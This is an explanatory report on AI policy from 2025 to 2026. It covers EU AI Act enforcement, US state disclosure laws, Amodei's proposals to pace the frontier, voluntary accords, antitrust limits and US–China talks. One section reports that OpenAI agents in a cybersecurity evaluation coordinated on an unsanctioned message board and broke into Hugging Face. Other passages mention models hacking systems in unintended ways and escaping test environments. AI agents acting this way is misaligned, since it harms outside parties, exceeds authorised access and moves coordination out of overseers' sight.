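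The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative. He says the requests showed that the Commission now expected companies to have their documents ready.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some of them had published no summary of their training data or had ignored informal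 requests, so at least a few had not done what the law already required.

OpenAI and Anthropic were more forthcoming. Both voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for further details on how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

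The Act may not cover the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. The Council of Europe convention has a similar exemption. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give some support to a wider reading of the Act, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate a model once it is on sale but not while its developer is testing it, and the summer's incidents suggest that testing can endanger other people.

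By late November, the only steps the Commission was known to have taken against developers were requests for information. It can fine a company that fails to answer, and it can order changes or evaluate the model itself. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to use every available power, including removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked for the means to verify claims about computing use and test results. Uuk, who summarises the letter, works for the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for strict rules.

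The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates for the duties on frontier models have not changed.

### Changes in company practice

Some companies adjusted what they publish as enforcement approached. Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety and transparency work follows the code. Much of that work, including tests before release, predates the code, so the law may have changed the company's paperwork more than its conduct. But OpenAI can no longer drop these practices at will, because it has told a regulator that it uses them to comply with the law.

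DeepSeek, which has signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code, published a policy on "systemic risk" on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists its four areas of concern as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These closely match the four risks in the EU code's safety chapter. DeepSeek may have borrowed from the code or from the many company frameworks that cover the same dangers.

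The policy sorts unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with models that other companies have already released. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how the tiers work:

- A model less capable than the best open-weight model in a risk area can go out after ordinary safety tests.
- A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model needs extra analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
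- A model at the level of the best closed models can have its weights published only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek will test models without the safeguards it runs on its own servers, which is sensible because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. But the policy's lowest tier moves up whenever a competitor publishes a stronger open model, so DeepSeek could release increasingly capable systems under its ordinary tests. The committee is mostly DeepSeek staff, and the company can rewrite the policy whenever it likes.

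### The American state laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue over severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote two public letters about the bill. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he recalled having "mixed feelings" about it. He feared that a law written before the risks were clear would lock in the wrong requirements. He wrote that Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where rules that turned out to matter little could take up most of the effort while the policy omitted larger risks. A company's own policy is much easier to revise than a statute.

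Anthropic then supported three narrower laws that mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, describes both laws. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will also require annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says it is the first state law to require them.

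The penalties under these laws are modest. New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. A company just large enough to fall under the act could face a fine about 15 times as high under the EU's rules, and the gap widens with turnover. SB 53 also requires a framework of the kind the Seoul signatories had already promised to publish, so much of the duty was familiar to those that had kept their promise.

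Federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws, could remove these duties or replace them with national ones. OpenAI sought protection from state laws in 2025 but supported more such laws by September 2026. Anthropic would accept pre-emption only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the state laws they replaced, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

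### Amodei's request for binding rules

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough and called for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments and banks, as proof that the risks had arrived.

Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A public agency or private firms authorised by the government could run them. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release or have it withdrawn. Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism, since officials could use this power to punish a company they disliked.

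Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay and promised substantial funding to support its policy proposals. The Decoder reports that the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU Act, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an outside evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

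The framework would bind Anthropic itself, which would have six months to hire its evaluator. It exempts small companies, which partly answers JD Vance's complaint that safety rules protect incumbents from start-ups. But a laboratory that trained a dangerous model on a smaller budget would also be exempt. Anthropic suggests reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability.

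The framework is weaker on incident reports than New York's law, which Anthropic supported. It would give developers 15 days to report, as California does, whereas New York allows 72 hours. If Congress copied the framework and overrode state law, companies would have longer to report in New York, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's condition for pre-emption.

Amodei wants democracies to form an international coalition that coordinates its safety rules, shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Anthropic's duties would therefore come from American law, and China would face restrictions it had not agreed to. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but a country outside the coalition would get the benefits only after accepting its members' standards.

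### Bad rules, or rules in general

Companies that resist a law often say they oppose bad rules, not regulation itself. This is more convincing if the company also backs another rule that would soon bind it. Anthropic backed such a rule after SB 1047, and xAI did so to a lesser degree when it signed the EU's safety chapter but rejected the rest. OpenAI's 2025 position is harder to defend this way because the company asked for relief from state laws on model security as a group, including laws not yet written. Its support for mandatory rules in 2026 may reflect a change of mind or a belief that such rules were coming anyway.

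Meta may still turn out to object only to the code. The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code, and the company can show that it manages systemic risks in its own way. If it gives the Commission full answers and access to its models, its refusal to sign will have mattered little.

Companies have most readily accepted duties to publish what they already write down. A power to stop a release would be a much greater burden on them, and Amodei has asked for one in the United States. The European Commission already has a similar power to restrict a model or take it off the European market, but it has not yet tried to use it against a company that wants to keep selling.

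## The 2026 call by AI companies to slow down, and the accords they signed

In the summer and autumn of 2026, many leading figures in American AI called for governments and companies to be able to slow the development of frontier AI. This was more demanding than the disclosure laws their companies had come to accept. Supporters call it pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. By December, several of their companies had signed two accords on AI safety, one with the White House and one with six governments. Neither accord is legally binding or limits the pace of development.

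### The employees' statement of July 2026

Staff of the frontier companies made the first collective request in July, in a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also wrote that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to back an international effort to create the technical means and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

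The signatories asked the US government to make a later slowdown possible, but did not call for one yet. Companies that let their staff sign did not commit to anything by doing so.

The statement had 1,386 signatories by 19 September, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Some signatories added personal comments. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 proposal and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a smaller American developer, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved.

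Critics quickly accused the signatories of trying to capture their regulators and of being naive about China, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They also complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. This complaint is only partly fair, because a company that stops alone falls behind those that continue. But competition does not explain why the companies had not already started on the tools, as Schulman suggested.

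### The Hugging Face attack and Amodei's essay

In the same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (METR, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

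In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons on 12 September for slowing down. One was the attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is his own judgement, and he did not show how he reached it. The other reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

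Amodei also said he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compared such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought even an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

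His idea of pacing is fairly mild. Companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported Amodei the same day, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing its development. OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen the safeguards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei, and *AI: Between Two Monsters* (Douglas, 2026), an opinion article on a conservative American site, credits all three with following Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators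 in.

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the week after these first calls. The releases were compatible with Amodei's definition, which lets a company release a model once its safeguards are ready. That definition rules out little while each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are ready.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian states. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

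Embedded evaluators are outsiders, for example from METR, who have roughly the same access to a company as its employees do. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei considers them essential to verification. It is hard to judge from outside how fast a company is progressing, because it could release nothing for six months while its internal models improved rapidly. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

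Coordination among democracies would involve frontier companies in those countries agreeing on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. He was referring at least partly to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

For the global step, the United States and other democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Douglas says Amodei thinks such an agreement must be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic, because a secret violation could tilt the balance of power. Methods of verifying limits on AI are still immature, so in the near term mostly narrow agreements would meet his condition. Douglas doubts that Cold War arms control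 is a useful guide, because an AI system, unlike a warhead, can serve civilians as well as armies.

Anthropic could take the first step alone, but its competitors would have to join in limiting the rate of progress, and a global agreement would require governments. Anthropic therefore has the least control over the duties that would slow AI the most.

### How far a lead over China allows democracies to slow down

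Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If American companies slow down more, Chinese developers could overtake them, which he regards as a serious threat to national security.

Suppose Chinese developers reach each level of capability nine months after the Americans do. If American companies slow to half speed while the Chinese continue at full speed, China catches up after 18 months. The Americans make nine months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain nine months for safety research. If they slow to two-thirds of full speed instead, China catches up after 27 months. The Americans make 18 months' worth of progress and again gain nine months. However much they slow down, the total delay equals the lead, and they can use that lead only once.

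Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. With a nine-month lead, democracies could not gain that much time by themselves without letting China pass them. The lead may be shorter. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan said Chinese models were "several months or more" behind the American frontier.

For this reason Amodei combines slowing down with stricter export controls, more action against chip smuggling and better security for model weights, all of which could lengthen the lead. Anthropic had argued in an earlier paper on competition with China that the democracies' advantage in computing power comes from their own innovation and American export controls. This is a poor opening offer for China, because the United States would make up for its own slowdown by holding China back, and would then negotiate from a stronger position.

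The arithmetic also assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese developers advance partly by imitating American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, and that months are the wrong measure of the lead. As AI takes over more research, that computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, as well as more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. He concludes that the United States could lose little by slowing down and could speed up again faster than China. Parrack considers the objections that China might pool its computing power when American companies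 cannot, and that export controls might fail. The second is especially serious, because without the controls the ratio could shrink just as the United States was relying on it.

Other writers accept that the lead is short and draw opposite conclusions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, opposes any slowdown. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He says the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

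The harm from a Chinese lead is also uncertain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. If a short Chinese lead would do limited damage, democracies could accept a larger slowdown than Amodei allows. The damage depends largely on whether recursive self-improvement would turn a small lead into a large one.

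### Replies from Washington, Meta and the critics of self-regulation

President Trump rejected the idea that weekend. Douglas quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that guardrails were possible, but that the people raising concerns were "bringing up things that won't happen". He disputed the risks as well as wanting to win the race, so a larger American lead might not have changed his mind.

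About a month before Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued the opposite, writing that any policy slowing American model releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to American leadership. Both men want to keep the lead, but Amodei would use part of it for safety. If the lead is several months long, Zuckerberg's argument is weak unless he can show why the remaining lead would not be enough.

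David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, responded at the end of September, after the companies had signed the White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks described the companies as "accepting responsibility" for AI safety and credited Trump's leadership. He praised the accord but did not address the case for slowing down.

Critics of self-regulation objected to who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay" the share sale. Less than two weeks later, according to Basu, Altman said that OpenAI would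 delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Karpf's better argument is a reply to Amodei, who had cited supervisors working inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf said that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can report a problem but cannot make the company fix it. Evaluators without such powers are still useful, because regulators can only punish violations that someone has detected.

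### What company chiefs asked of the Security Council

On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief, Clément Delangue, addressed the Security Council. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejects global regulation of AI. Between them, the three company chiefs asked for shared tests of AI models, reporting of serious incidents, a ban on biological weapons made with AI, and ways for countries to verify each other's compliance.

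Governments could agree on shared tests without a treaty, through the existing network of AI safety institutes, although China is not a member. California law already required incident reporting, but no international body had a right to receive the reports.

The ban on biological weapons would add less than it seems. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which binds both the United States and China, already prohibits such weapons "whatever their origin or method of production", including any designed with AI. But the convention has no inspectors and does not require AI developers to check whether their models can help make a pathogen, so rules requiring inspections and these checks would add to existing law.

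Verification between countries is the most demanding request, because only governments can admit each other's inspectors. A company could at most promise to cooperate.

The Security Council can create binding duties for every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it ordered all states to ban terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. But guests at its meetings cannot propose or vote on resolutions, and the United States and China can each veto them.

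### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. The signatories were Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general.

The accord is one page of text and one page of signatures. The signatories said that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should have.

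| Layer | What a company should do | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | The staff who run the controls |
| Internal review | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and that staff fix the problems they find | A team inside the company |
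| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | An outside organisation |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed | The company's own directors |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them regardless.

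Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord imposes no regulatory requirement on them. He also compared it to "a constitution", which is misleading because courts can enforce a constitution. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

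The accord has some value. Its controls apply during training, which the Council of Europe convention largely exempts and the EU's AI Act may exempt too. Its clause on unintended hacking addresses a problem that three signatories had recently reported in their own models. The accord also commits Meta and SpaceXAI to external audits, which Illinois will require by law only from 2028.

But each company decides how strict its controls are, and none of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all promised in Seoul in 2024 to set such thresholds. Deutscher notes that the six companies already followed several of the practices, and that leading developers' safeguards against malicious activity had sometimes failed.

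Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but it could sign the White House accord without making a commitment that any regulator could hold it to.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump said he was considering a 10-person committee on AI safety and would soon appoint an "AI czar". Such a committee would need legal powers from Congress before it could punish a company for ignoring the accord.

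### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

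The promise of alerts is more useful than the promise of testing. When agents escape from one company's test environment, a quick warning could help other developers find the same weakness. Testing is promised only "where appropriate," so a company can decide that a test is inappropriate.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. It could not begin a reciprocal agreement between the two frontier states, because neither signed. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted promises in it that two of their main competitors did not make. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so their absence from Paris does not mean they reject voluntary commitments in general, though they may prefer to make them to their own government.

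The governments that signed the Paris Call did not promise to turn it into legislation, so for the companies it remains a voluntary commitment.

### The antitrust dispute

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are particularly hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output, because they leave customers with less choice or higher prices. A promise among developers to delay better models could look much like such an agreement, even if the motive was safety.

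On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The claim looks weak if it rests on public statements alone. Executives can favour the same policy without agreeing to do anything, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. A written agreement to delay models would be much easier to challenge in court.

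Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of work. Companies can probably share test methods and incident warnings under existing law, but an agreement to limit how fast capabilities grow would carry much greater antitrust risk.

Before the September essay, an article in Lawfare, a site on national security law, argued that both real and imagined antitrust risks discourage frontier developers from cooperating on safety, and that this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. The article quotes a leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every company makes its restraint conditional on the others, somebody has to bring them together, and antitrust law discourages the companies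 from doing it themselves.

The White House accord does not solve this problem, although its signatories agreed to meet regularly. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval did not protect oil companies that had fixed prices, because only Congress could grant immunity. In November 2026, most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *AI & Antitrust*). Guidance could reassure companies about what regulators would do, but it would not stop private customers from suing.

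Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by requiring every frontier company by law to wait before using a new model for research, because the companies would then not have to agree on anything with each other.

### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

Amodei proposed such a rule on 30 November. By then he wanted to replace much of what Anthropic had offered voluntarily with legal duties for the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles for legislation, and Lifland quotes many of the details:

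- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
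- To pace the frontier, Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Under this plan, the government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Amodei had asked in June for a power to block unsafe releases. Covering training and internal use matters because the Hugging Face attack began in a test, before any release. He wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is still poor.

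The waiting period is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement, in which a model that is good at research helps build a better one, which then does the same. A compulsory wait makes each round take longer. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He considers the rule promising but the wait too short.

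Anthropic also took steps on its own. It had begun working with embedded evaluators, and it promised to experiment with a 14-day waiting period. It delayed a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The wait gives Anthropic practice with a rule it wants Congress to impose. By Lifland's model, the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

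In June, Anthropic was willing to let federal law override state laws that were no stricter. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. A company seeking only the appearance of regulation would be more likely to ask for protection from state laws and lawsuits in return for federal rules.

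The second essay says less about a reciprocal agreement. Amodei still supports international coordination, but Lifland notes that he mentions it sparingly and seems to think domestic measures could make the risks very small. He backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which deal with chip exports and security. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

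Amodei also defends building frontier models as a way to improve the industry. He says that when Anthropic adopts a good safety practice, job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and other companies then copy the practice. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz accepts that companies copy each other's safety practices, but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify the acceleration. The dispute matters for a treaty because Anthropic's willingness to accept limits depends on its view that it can build superintelligence safely. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Anthropic alone would make that decision.

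### Which requests became duties

None of these requests had become a binding duty by early December 2026. Some of the promises applied to the companies that made them, and a few let outsiders check whether the companies kept them.

| Request or promise | Who would bear the duty | What had happened by early December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International tools for pacing | The US government | Employees had signed a statement | Nobody |
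| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then every frontier company | Anthropic had begun voluntarily | Nobody; evaluators can report problems |
| Limits on pace in democracies | Frontier companies in those countries | No agreement | Nobody |
| Requests to the Security Council | Mainly states | Company chiefs had made speeches | The Council, if it passed a binding resolution |
| White House accord | The six signatories | Signed; voluntary | The companies' own boards |
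| Paris Call | Ten companies and six governments | Signed; voluntary | Nobody |
| Amodei's federal law | Every frontier company it covered | Proposed | Regulators and courts, if Congress passed it |
| 14-day waiting period | Anthropic | Promised as an experiment | Anthropic |

Several parts of the accords overlap with existing laws. A large developer that conceals a serious incident may break California's law regardless of what it promised in Paris, and the European Commission can demand access to a model whether or not its developer has invited evaluators. These laws do not limit how fast a company may develop AI. If evaluators found that Anthropic had used a new model for research after 10 days instead of 14, they could report the breach, but no regulator could order the company to wait the remaining four days.

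## Talks between the United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026

Evaluators and waiting periods inside American companies do not restrain Chinese developers, so a reciprocal duty depends on the two governments. They have discussed AI directly, on and off, since May 2024. By early December 2026, the talks had produced a shared sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, and a spoken understanding on military AI that American officials have described. None of these is a treaty or limits the systems that either country's companies may build.

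### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their delegations held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the state television report that 中国网 carried in October 2026, they discussed the risks of the technology and its global governance. Each government issued its own summary instead of a joint text. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments held no second session before Biden left office.

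Biden and Xi made the firmest statement of the period in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the same wording, so each can hold the other to it.

The United States had already made this promise with Britain and France in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The promise applies to the two states themselves, which is rare in AI diplomacy. But it is a political commitment without legal force, and neither side can check it, because no government would open its nuclear command system to a rival. It also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country can still use AI to interpret radar data or to advise a president on whether an attack has begun, so a leader who makes the final decision could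 still be acting on a false report.

### Trump and Xi, October 2025 to May 2026

AI was a minor subject when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025. Xi named it as one of several promising areas for cooperation, along with fighting money laundering and infectious disease. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the outcome as a trade deal, with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies.

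AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the Chinese account, the two presidents had a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to begin a dialogue between their governments. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, says in the same television report that they also reached an understanding in principle on a channel for incidents.

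The two governments emphasised different things afterwards. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that Washington came away "advertising deals" and Beijing "advertising a doctrine". The doctrine was a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments now use but define differently.

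The AI dialogue took four months to arrange. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called it the first under the Trump administration. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected it to tighten its technology controls anyway.

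### "Exactly where it is"

The first exchange took place in New York in September 2026, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng were there for trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

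Trump took a different position in public. On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also," and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The DOJ, the US Department of Justice, enforces American law and has no authority over a Chinese developer that stays in China.

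Hours later, Xi stood next to Trump and said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes him as suggesting at their meeting that the two countries continue the dialogue and guard together against the misuse of AI.

Xi's words do not support Trump's claim that China wanted to leave everything as it was. China wanted more talks and had been asking for stronger global rules for years. Trump's claim is closer to the truth if he meant limits on frontier models, because Xi did not propose any. The two presidents' positions on such limits were compatible, and neither had asked the other for a concession.

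### The texts of September 2026

The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit late on 25 September. Xinhua published China's list the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items on China's list.

| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super Intelligence (SI) | AI |
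| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agree to establish one |
| Which incidents count | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duty to send or answer a warning | None | None |

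The texts match closely enough to show that officials negotiated the wording. The clearest difference is in what they call the technology. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses only "AI". Trump's term covers AI in general, so it makes the dialogue sound more ambitious than it is.

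Before the summit, Bessent proposed a notification mechanism, which implies that one side tells the other when something happens. Both final texts mention only a "communication channel", which seems weaker. Either government may have asked for the softer phrase, or Bessent may have been using his term loosely.

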